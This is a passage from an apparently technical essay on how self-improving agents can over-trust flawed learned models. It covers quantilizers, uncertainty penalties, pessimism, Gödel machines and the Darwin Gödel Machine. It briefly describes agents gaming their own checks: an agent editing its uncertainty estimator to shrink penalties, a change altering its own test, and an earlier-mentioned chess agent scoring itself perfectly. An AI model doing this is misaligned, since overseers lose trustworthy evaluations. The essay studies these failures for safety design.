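A small example shows why 11 is the limit. An agent gets a reward of 1 per step until it slips into a state that gives no reward forever. In reality, action A never slips and action B slips 1% of the time, but the model swaps these probabilities. At an effective horizon h, never slipping is worth h, and slipping with probability δ at each step is worth h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). For h = 11, the two values are 11 and 10, so B is worth 1 point more than A in the model but 1 point less in reality. At any longer horizon, the difference is more than 1 point in each case.

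The safe horizon grows slowly as the model improves. For ε = 1:

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe effective horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Planning about ten times as far therefore takes a model with about a hundredth of the error.

The guarantee only rules out reversals in which both the predicted advantage and the true loss are large. Suppose that A never slips and B slips 2% of the time, but the model assigns each a 1% chance of slipping. The largest error is still 0.01. At a horizon of 11 steps, the model's estimate for each action is 10 points, but the true values are 11 for A and 9.17 for B. An agent that switches from A to B because of a tiny predicted advantage loses about 1.83 points.

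The larger difficulty is that δ is the model's worst error over all states and actions. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single state, then δ = 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 falls to two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. An agent can estimate its model's average error from held-back records, but it can't measure the worst error in places where it has no records. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing how quickly the required accuracy rises as plans get longer than for certifying a particular model.

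### How hard to select

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still choose badly if it compares too many candidates. How badly depends on how often the model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of a true value and an error. It examines what happens to the average true value of the options an agent considers as the agent keeps raising the minimum score.

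A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that extremely strict selection can be no better than choosing at random, because the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average for all options. This happens if the errors are independent of the true values, somewhat more than heavy-tailed, and much heavier-tailed than the true values. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails, as bell-curve errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as selection gets stricter. The results differ because an extreme score most likely comes from an enormous error in the heavy-tailed case, and from a good option with a moderate error in the light-tailed case.

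A simple model of rare breakdowns has a similar effect. In the running example, true gains vary by 1 point and forecast errors by 2. Suppose that for one change in 1,000 the learned model also breaks down and forecasts a gain of 50 points, whatever the change really does. An agent that always takes the highest forecast gets these results:

| Candidates compared | Chance that a broken forecast wins | Expected true gain |
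|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.78 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.01 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.53 points |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 points |

A larger search helps at first, but past a few hundred candidates it mostly finds broken forecasts. Searching 16 candidates at a time would give the agent little warning of this, because only about one batch in 60 contains a broken forecast.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one doesn't necessarily solve this. Developers who train language models on a learned reward often add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two policies' choices differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost zero KL divergence from the original. Such a policy behaves like the original nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Because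 KL divergence is an average, these rare outputs barely increase it, however high they score.

Kwa and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring. They used two reward models to score tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts that one of the models would score unusually highly, but found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true values, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this assumption. Nobody seems to have measured the tails for a model that forecasts self-changes.

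Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called a quantilizer that fixes the strength of selection in advance. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of options that the designer considers acceptable, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these options by predicted value and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks a random option from the best-looking 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal with the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

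The rule comes with a bound on harm that doesn't require anyone to know where the predictions are wrong. Write D(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution and c(a) for its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q, so its expected cost is at most

Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the expected cost of the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, the expected harm from the agent's choice is at most ten times that from a random draw from the base distribution.

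In the example with broken forecasts, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% picks a broken forecast 1% of the time and has an expected true gain of about 0.78 points, however large the pool of candidates. Drawing from the top 1% raises the share of broken picks to 10% and the expected gain to 1.09 points, which is higher than in any row of the table. But if the agent draws from the top 0.1%, every option it picks is a broken forecast and the expected gain is zero. A good q therefore depends on how common breakdowns are, which the agent may not know. A larger q limits the damage if the agent guesses wrong.

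The bound covers a single choice. If each choice has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 choices is 63%. The bound also assumes that the base distribution is mostly harmless, and an agent that proposes its own changes may not have such a distribution to start from.

### What a limited search gives up

The main drawback of this approach is that a search limited to familiar kinds of changes misses good changes that are less familiar. This is clearest with quantilizers, because the limit on their probability of picking a bad option applies to good options too. If one proposed change in 100,000 would be a breakthrough, an agent that draws at random from the top 1% adopts it in at most one round in 1,000, even if the model predicts its value perfectly. An agent that compared a million candidates and took the best would probably find it in the first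 round.

Spieler and Behnke's results show the cost in practice. The small search did well when it started from a strong policy. When they tried it with TD-MPC2, a system whose own policy is much weaker, the wide search was well ahead on two of the three groups of tasks:

| Average score with TD-MPC2 | Policy alone | Small search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 367 | 433 | 657 |
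| HumanoidBench | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The two planners also search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the amount of search. Still, Spieler and Behnke give a plausible reason for the gap. The small search stays close to what the policy already does and can get stuck there, while the wide search tries a greater variety of actions. When they also used the small search during training, performance was slightly worse on the hardest tasks because the search explored less. Limiting the search seems to reduce performance only a little when the agent starts near a good solution, and much more when it doesn't.

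*RENEW* suggests a way to reduce some of this drawback by repairing the model where it is weak, so that a search can go there more safely. It looks for states where an ensemble of models disagrees, generates several imagined next steps from each state, and asks a judge which is the most realistic. The judge has to ignore success, because a judge who rates success may prefer a run that reaches the exit of a maze by passing through a wall. In mazes of 10 × 10 cells, 1,600 such judgments raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen at random.

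These judgments came from a program with access to the true rules, and the experiment measured the model's accuracy without training a policy to see whether exploitation fell. The repair may work poorly for self-changes, because people can easily see that nobody walks through walls but may find it much harder to judge which of two predicted test results for a new training procedure is realistic. It also takes many judgments to replace real data. In one experiment, a model trained from scratch needed about a million judgments to reach the accuracy that 1,000 real transitions gave.

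### From actions to self-changes

The experiments with the *Doom* agent, the robots and the mazes concern policies that choose actions in an environment with fixed rules. Applying their results to an agent that edits itself is an inference, and some results fit that case better than others.

Whether errors compound depends on what the learned model predicts. If it simulates a changed agent's behaviour step by step, errors build up as they do in a simulated robot run. Xie and colleagues' predictor forecasts the result of each task directly, so it has no simulated steps over which errors could build up. The safe-horizon formula doesn't apply to such a model, though a single forecast can still be badly wrong.

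Errors build up when an agent plans several changes in a row. The forecast for the fifth change assumes that the first four worked as predicted, so it starts from a version of the agent that has never run. The closest equivalent of Janner and colleagues' short runs is to start every forecast from a version with real test results and look only one change ahead. This should help, but one change to an agent can be a much larger move than one step of a robot. A new training procedure may alter the agent's behaviour on every task, in which case test results from the starting version are of little use for predicting how the changed version will behave.

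The exploitability theorem doesn't strictly apply to most searches over self-changes. It assumes the search covers an open subset of policies, which requires the agent to be able to adjust its behaviour in each state independently. A batch of 16 edits is a finite set, so it doesn't qualify. A neural network's weights can vary continuously, but a network with far fewer weights than possible situations can't adjust its behaviour in each one independently. Reversed rankings can still occur in both cases, but the theorem doesn't prove that they must.

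The results on selection carry over more directly. Kwa and colleagues' threshold theorems and the quantilizer bound apply to any ranked options, including proposed edits, as long as their assumptions about errors and the base distribution hold. But a self-improving agent may change its own base distribution. Suppose that a flaw appears in one of every 1,000 edits the agent proposes, that the agent always draws from the top 10%, and that it retrains its proposer after each round to produce more edits like the ones it picked. The flaw's share of proposals can rise tenfold in each round, from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. Each round follows the quantilizer rule, but after three rounds the rule no longer limits the flaw. An agent can prevent this by drawing every batch from its original proposer, but then it never gets better at proposing changes.

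## Third view: subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain

A limited search avoids unfamiliar changes even when some of them are good. An agent can instead search widely and mark each forecast down for its uncertainty. This approach is known as pessimism. It ranks changes by a cautious estimate,

ĝ − λu,

where ĝ is the predicted gain, u estimates how far the forecast may miss, and λ sets the degree of caution. Keeping the present version scores zero, so the agent adopts the change with the highest cautious estimate only if that estimate is positive.

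Suppose the learned model predicts a gain of 3 points for change A, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 6 points for change B, with an uncertainty of 4.

| λ | Cautious estimate for A | Cautious estimate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 4.00 | B |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | A |
| 1.645 | 2.18 | −0.58 | A |
| 7 | −0.50 | −22.00 | neither |

The agent switches from B to A at λ = 3/3.5, or about 0.86. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard error u, then λ = 1.645 makes the cautious estimate a 95% lower bound. This means that, for a change fixed in advance, the estimate has a 95% chance of falling below the true gain.

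Pessimism makes most sense when the agent can't try a change before adopting it and a bad change would do serious harm. Shrinkage alone may not separate the options in such a case. If true gains vary by 4 points around zero, the posterior means are nearly tied, at 2.95 for A and 3.00 for B. But B has about a 14% chance of making the agent worse, while A has almost none. An agent that can easily go back to its old version may as well try B. If B might damage the part of the agent that judges later changes, A is the better choice. Pessimism also avoids the weak point of shrinkage, its need for a prior over true gains, but it requires a trustworthy u.

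### Penalties and forbidden regions

Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out until it has finished. An agent that changes itself without first testing the changes is in a similar position, although applying the results to it is an inference.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for how much a learned model overrates a policy. Take any step of a simulated run. The model predicts some next state, and the real environment would have produced another. Let G be the true value of the state the model predicts minus the true value of the state that would really follow, each averaged over chance. Then

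predicted return − true return = γ × (the discounted sum of G over the simulated run).

Moving the sum to the other side shows that the true return equals the policy's return in the model with each reward r replaced by r − γG. Replacing G with its absolute value never raises this return, so it gives a lower bound on the true return.

The agent can't calculate G, because G depends on true values. It can limit G, however. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a model that puts at most a share u of its probability on wrong next states has |G| ≤ u/(1 − γ). The agent therefore trains its policy inside the model on the penalised reward

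r − λu, with λ = γ/(1 − γ).

Whatever policy comes out, its penalised return is no higher than its true return.

The λ in this proof is very large. With γ = 0.99 it is 99, so a model error of 1% subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, which cancels nearly all the reward a step can bring. In practice, Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and use the largest standard deviation as u. They say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by hand.

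They tested it on 12 sets of records from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The penalised method beat Janner and colleagues' unpenalised method on 11 of them. The exception was a set of Hopper records in which half the data came from a fully trained policy. On that set, the penalised method scored 23.7, the unpenalised method scored 56.0, and imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9.

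With the penalty, the agent could still learn behavior that was not in the records. Yu and colleagues' method used records of a simulated cheetah running to train it to jump while running. The return was 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, and the best recorded run had a return of 1,809. When an ant robot had to run at an angle to its recorded direction, the return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

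In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. They divide all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known only if the agent can guarantee that the model's error is at most α. When a simulated run enters the unknown region, it moves to a state called HALT and collects a large negative reward from then on. In practice, they train four models and treat a combination as unknown when any two disagree by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues note that their own softer penalty may have an advantage, because a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states without ending the run.

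Kidambi and colleagues prove that, if the starting states are known and rewards lie between −1 and 1, their pessimistic model overestimates any policy's value by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 1.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. For γ = 0.99, it is 198 points on a scale from −100 to 100, which is as uninformative as the margin in Janner and colleagues' bound.

Kidambi and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. An agent that planned in the learned model without a safeguard improved at first, but on three of four simulated robots its real performance dropped after a few hundred rounds of policy updates. With the HALT state, learning was stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a penalty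 like Yu and colleagues' to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

### What the guarantee promises

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the most general argument for pessimism. It splits an agent's shortfall from the best policy into parts. One part comes from ordinary ignorance about the best policy. Pessimism removes another part, which the paper calls spurious correlation and which is the same thing as the optimizer's curse.

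A version of their proof for a simple list of changes takes one line. Suppose every forecast misses by at most its u, so |ĝ(i) − g(i)| ≤ u(i) for every candidate i. Let b be the truly best change and c the one with the highest ĝ − u. Then

g(c) ≥ ĝ(c) − u(c) ≥ ĝ(b) − u(b) ≥ g(b) − 2u(b).

With the penalty, the agent loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best change, however bad the forecasts for the other changes are. An agent that picks the highest raw forecast is only guaranteed g(c) ≥ g(b) − u(b) − u(c), and u(c) may be very large after a wide search.

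Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between actions that the data cover unevenly. For example, suppose one change is worth 1 point, 99 others are worth nothing, and a single test of any change has a standard error of 1. The data include 100 tests of the good change and one test of each of the others. The good change's average is close to 1, but the highest of the other 99 results is typically about 2.5, so an agent that picks the change with the highest average almost never picks the good one. If the agent first subtracts 3.29 times each average's own standard error, the good change drops to about 0.67 and the best of the others to about −0.8, and the agent picks the good change more than 99% of the time.

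For sequences of decisions, Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step, subtracting the penalty from each estimated value and then picking the best action. The resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. For environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, they show that no method can do much better with the same data. Kidambi and colleagues similarly show that if the records don't cover what the best policy does, every offline method falls substantially short of that policy in the worst case.

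These guarantees limit losses, but a cautious estimate can still rank two policies in the wrong order, which is the kind of error *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers. The guarantees also require the error bounds to hold for all states and actions at once, so it is not enough for each bound to be right 95% of the time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), which goes through the same algorithm, also assumes in its proof that every uncertainty bound is valid.

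### Lower bounds for many candidates

Suppose an agent considers 16 useless changes and calculates an independent 95% lower bound for each. Each bound has a 5% chance of lying above zero by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%.

In more than half of all rounds, a change that does nothing appears beneficial with 95% confidence, because selection inflates cautious estimates just as it inflates forecasts.

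The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the candidates. With K candidates, each bound is allowed a 0.05/K chance of failing. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most K × 0.05/K = 5%, even if the errors are related. If the errors follow a bell curve, the number of standard errors to subtract grows with the number of candidates. The last column assumes a standard error of 2 points.

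| Candidates | Chance that an uncorrected bound is wrong | Standard errors to subtract | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 56% | 2.73 | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.29 | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.89 | 7.8 points |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 4.42 | 8.8 points |

The penalty grows slowly with K, so a large search remains practical if the errors follow a bell curve. But K has to include every change whose forecast the agent looked at, across all rounds, even those it discarded early. An agent that corrects for 16 candidates in each round, but not for the number of rounds, still has up to a 40% chance of at least one false bound in ten independent rounds. To reduce that to 5%, it must treat the ten rounds as one search through 160 candidates and subtract 3.42 standard errors.

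A valid correction limits how often a round contains a false bound, but not what share of the adopted changes are harmful. In the earlier case, the average change loses a point, true gains vary by 1 point and forecast errors by 2. With the correction for 16 candidates, the agent adopts something in only about 3% of rounds, and about a third of what it adopts is harmful. Harmful adoptions then happen in about 1% of rounds, well within the 5% limit, but only about two-thirds of the adopted changes help, not the 95% someone might expect from that limit. Estimating this share requires a prior, so pessimism doesn't entirely avoid the dispute over priors.

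The calculation also relies on u being right. In the earlier example with broken forecasts, a penalty of 8 or 9 points is too small to cancel a predicted gain of 50. To reject such a forecast, the agent needs a u that becomes very large exactly where the model has broken down.

### Do uncertainty estimates catch the errors that a search finds?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) first compared six uncertainty measures with the model's actual errors on records from other policies. Then they trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the true environment to find the model's errors. The second test is much closer to what a self-improving agent needs, because it uses errors made on policies optimised inside the model.

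The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the actual error. A correlation of 1 means the measure ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information about their order.

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' records | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' records | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the ensemble's predictions | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
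| Largest disagreement between two models (*MOReL*) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (*MOPO*) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On HalfCheetah, even the best measure was clearly worse at ranking the errors that exploiting policies had found, though on Hopper it did just as well. Lu and colleagues conclude that better penalties are needed to detect the errors that actually arise. Results were mixed for the largest errors, which are the most dangerous. A step with one of the top 1% of errors had a higher penalty than another step about 93% of the time. But these errors are rare, so most alarms based on the penalty would still be false. The average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, was about 0.25.

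The measures detected model errors better than they detected unfamiliar states. Sometimes the model's predictions far from its data were correct and had low uncertainty. This helps explain how a penalised agent can learn jumping from records of running. It also means that a low u is not evidence that a change is familiar.

Lu and colleagues also found that simulated runs don't have to be short. The model's errors came in spikes from which a run could recover, and longer runs with larger penalties usually improved performance. When they tuned the settings for each of 12 sets of records, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the best run length from 5 to 47 steps. Tuning raised the average score from 34 to 65. On the Hopper records where the penalty had originally done harm, the score rose from 25 to 106. So the penalty can work very well, but only with the right λ, and Lu and colleagues call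 tuning it separately for each environment unrealistic. One rule that set λ automatically, with the same target everywhere, reached an average score of 49.

Members of an ensemble can also be wrong together. They usually have the same design and learn from the same records, so a gap in the records may cause the same error in all of them. Their disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose five models forecast each change. Each model's error has a variance of 4, with 3 shared by all five and 1 specific to that model. The forecasts then differ by about 1 point, but their average typically misses by √(3 + 1/5) = 1.79 points. An agent that takes the 1-point spread as its standard error and considers 16 useless changes will find at least one false "95%" bound in 96% of rounds. Correcting for 16 candidates only reduces this to 65%. Adding more models barely helps, because the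 shared part of the error stays at 1.73 points.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raise a different doubt. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else, so every penalty became zero. If penalties work by guarding against model error, the agent should have done at least as well as before, but it failed on most of the tasks.

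| Records | Leading penalty method, learned model | Same method, true model | Sims and colleagues' method, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The cause is the short simulated runs that Janner and colleagues introduced. The agent learns the value of each state from its estimate for the next one. If every run stops after k steps, some states appear only at the end of a run. The agent uses their values to update earlier states but never updates the values themselves, so nothing corrects a value that is too high. The policy then steers the agent toward these states, and the overestimate spreads. In the benchmark tasks, estimated values grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them,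 while the rewards in the model stayed below 10. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had been fixing this problem by accident, because states at the edge of reach tend to lie far from the records, where the penalty is high. Their own method trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, so it is pessimistic about values instead of about the model. Their conclusion weakens the benchmark results as evidence that penalties protect against model exploitation. It doesn't refute the idea, since Lu and colleagues used replays to compare the penalties with model errors directly and found that the two were related, though imperfectly. Sims and colleagues also note that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

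The edge-of-reach problem doesn't arise for an agent that forecasts the effect of each self-change directly. It could presumably arise for an agent that plans several changes ahead and adds a guess about how promising the last version would be. No forecast corrects that guess if no plan ever continues from that version.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview from August, still presents penalties as a common safeguard. But *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) points out that misjudged uncertainty often makes penalised methods perform worse. It treats the model as a random variable, so uncertainty about transitions enters the objective directly. This moves back towards the Bayesian approach of the first view.

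*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ensemble with a classifier trained to distinguish simulated steps from real ones. A policy loses reward for steps that the classifier judges likely to be simulated. In principle, this gives a lower bound on the true return for any model and any policy, however far the policy has moved from the data. But the bound holds only if the classifier is the best possible one. A classifier trained without real examples of some behaviour is unlikely to recognise simulated steps of it, so the problem remains in a different form.

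### The bias towards the present version

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that keeps a probability for every world model in a large set and needs no explicit uncertainty estimate. At each step it takes the most probable models, enough to cover a share β of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. When its own prospects look much worse than what a mentor might achieve, it lets the mentor choose. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe.

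Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help with a probability that falls to zero. They also prove that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any given type of event. Nobody has to tell it which events are bad. For any event that has never happened, the agent can imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. Until then, this world fits the agent's experience as well as the real one does. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering that world, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

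The required β can be very close to 100%. If the agent initially gives the true world a probability of 1%, and the doomsday copy a hundredth of that, the proof guarantees 95% safety only for β ≥ 99.9995%. The true world also has to be in the agent's set of models, and the agent can't be built as described because the calculation is intractable in general.

The main drawback of pessimism for a self-improving agent is that it can block new kinds of self-change, however good they are. Adopting one is an unprecedented event, and by Cohen and Hutter's theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never cause such an event on its own initiative. The agent could still improve without doing anything unprecedented. In one of their examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to choose the better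 one more than half the time.

Ordinary penalties have a milder form of the same bias. The present version has a long record, so the agent is fairly sure how well it performs, while every alternative is marked down for its uncertainty. In the earlier example, the agent chooses among 16 changes with true gains that vary by 1 point around zero and forecast errors of 2 points. With the corrected penalty of 5.5 points, it adopts a change in only 11% of rounds. Those changes gain 1.25 points on average, so the agent improves by about 0.14 points per round. An agent that simply took the best forecast would gain 0.79 points per round, so the penalty gives up more than four-fifths of the available improvement. If the average change instead loses a point, the agent that takes the best forecast loses 0.21 points per round, while the pessimistic agent stays slightly above zero. Whether the penalty helps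 therefore depends on how good the proposals are, which the agent was not supposed to need to know. According to Cohen and Hutter, a 2003 experiment by Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

The bias can also sustain itself, because an agent that never adopts unfamiliar changes collects no data about them, and their penalties never fall. The performance of Kidambi and colleagues' method depended heavily on its data. It reached a return of 3,642 on Hopper and 3,709 on the two-legged Walker2d with records from a partly trained policy, but 2,354 and 1,290 with the same amount of data from an untrained policy.

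Keeping the present version deserves a penalty too if its tasks change or it has a hidden flaw, because its record may then be out of date or misleading. If the agent can edit its own uncertainty estimator, it could also make the ensemble's members more alike. That would reduce their disagreement, and so lower the penalty on every later change, without making any forecast more accurate. The estimator therefore needs the same protection as the judge of new versions.

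### A penalty for adopting, a bonus for testing

When an agent can try things out, the usual advice in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus for uncertainty rather than a penalty. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Cohen and Hutter likewise started with an earlier optimistic agent, which assumed it was in the best of its plausible worlds, and made it assume the worst.

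A penalty for uncertainty suits choosing which change to adopt, and a bonus suits choosing which to test. If an agent tests an overrated change, it uses up a test but discovers the error and gains a record where its model was weak. If it adopts the change untested, it may be unable to undo the mistake. With λ = 1, the penalty gives A 2.5 points and B 2, so the agent should adopt A. The bonus gives A 3.5 and B 10, so it should test B.

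If true gains vary by 4 points around zero, the agent can expect about 3.0 points from either change without a test. If the agent can learn the exact value of one change before picking the better option, testing A raises the expected gain only to 3.2 points, because the agent already knows roughly what A is worth. Testing B raises it to 4.1.

Eysenbach and colleagues find that an optimistic learned model can help an agent explore. In their method, the model that makes the lower bound highest is biased towards successful outcomes, and the penalty for unrealistic steps prevents this bias from inflating the estimate.

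A bonus is only appropriate if the test is safe. If a change could do damage during a trial, for instance by deleting files or altering the test itself, the agent should also be cautious before the trial. Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves the first unfamiliar step to its mentor. If the agent can run a change safely in isolation, a test provides new evidence about the change, which adjusting the forecast cannot do. Suppose a test of B shows a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 1, independent of the forecast's error. Combining the test with the forecast gives an estimate of 5.1 points with a standard error of 0.97. At λ = 1, the cautious estimate for B is then 4.1 points, so B beats A even under the pessimist's rule.

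## Fourth view: accept a change only after a real test or a proof

An agent can also use its learned model to find possible changes to itself, but not to make the final decision. It adopts a change only after the change passes a real test or the agent proves that it helps.

A search tends to find changes that the learned model overrates, but a later test on new tasks doesn't share this bias, because luck on those tasks had no influence on the choice. In the earlier example with broken forecasts, a search through 10,000 changes almost always ended on one that was worth nothing on average. A large enough test would show a gain near zero, so the agent would keep its present version and lose only the effort spent on the test.

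Testing also avoids the main difficulties of shrinkage and pessimism, because the agent needs neither a prior over true gains nor a reliable estimate of where its model is wrong. If it tests only the winner, it has run a single test, so it does not have to correct for all 10,000 candidates it looked at, as it would if it relied on cautious forecasts.

### Undoing changes that don't pay off

An early version of this idea adopts changes first and judges them later. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, described a learner that lives only once and can't repeat any part of its life. Some of its actions change its own policy. From time to time, it compares how fast it has earned reward since each change that it still keeps. Write R(t) for its total reward up to time t, and v₁, v₂ and so on for the times of those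 changes, oldest first. The learner undoes changes until

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

Suppose a learner using the success-story algorithm has 100 points after 1,000 steps. It had 30 points when it made a change at step 400, and 78 when it made another at step 800. It has earned an average of 0.100 points per step since the start, 0.117 since step 400 and 0.110 since step 800. The average since step 800 is lower than the average since step 400, so the learner undoes the change from step 800 and keeps the one from step 400.

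The algorithm needs no forecasts. A useless change that survives one check by luck also has to survive the next, which counts all the reward since the change. But the algorithm credits a change with all the reward that follows it, so if the tasks get easier, a useless change looks good. It also can't prevent a change from doing damage that the old policy can't repair. The learner's policy decides when the checks happen, because Schmidhuber wanted the learner to be able to wait for delayed rewards. But a harmful change could presumably make the learner put off the check that would undo it.

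### Requiring a proof

In a later design, the machine changes nothing until it has a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, combines an ordinary problem solver with a program that searches for proofs. The search looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the present code.

Once the search finds a proof, the machine switches to the rewritten code. If it didn't switch, the present code would keep searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one, and in this sense Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the old function, which should stop it from giving itself a perfect score as the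 chess agent did.

Proofs can also replace tests that would take too long. To measure how much reward a policy earns over a lifetime, a machine would have to follow that policy for its only lifetime, but it can check a proof quickly.

The proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the machine's initial code and the environment. The environment axioms might state that the environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions. If the real environment isn't in that set, a proof can be valid and its conclusion false. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a Gödel machine ran the household agent and had an axiom that longer reasoning never lowers the completion rate. This axiom contradicts none of the others, and the machine might use it to prove that it should reason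 for thousands of tokens. But the length limit on its replies would often cut the agent off before it named an action.

Observations may not expose a false axiom quickly. Schmidhuber points out that a prediction with a probability below 1 isn't contradicted when the predicted event doesn't happen. This protects the machine from inconsistency, but it also lets a wrong probability stay in the axioms through a long run of bad results.

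If the environment axioms come from a learned model, a search for provably good rewrites is another search inside that model. For the reasons given in earlier sections, it can pick rewrites that are provably good only because the model is wrong. A better theorem prover would search more thoroughly, but it would not make the axioms more accurate.

Proofs are more convincing when a change affects only computation. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine proves that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time it takes to install the faster version. The proof relies mainly on facts about hardware and code, which the machine can know exactly. The effects of most useful changes to a language-model agent depend on more than such facts. A tool for running tests may help one agent and confuse another, and a description of the hardware isn't enough to predict which. A Gödel machine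 also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there will always be true statements it can't prove.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark. Its agent consists of a fixed language model and program code that the agent can rewrite. The system keeps an archive of versions and repeatedly picks one as a parent. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

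The system estimates a version's promise from its test score and favours high scorers with few children. It saves money by testing in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, each child first gets 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.

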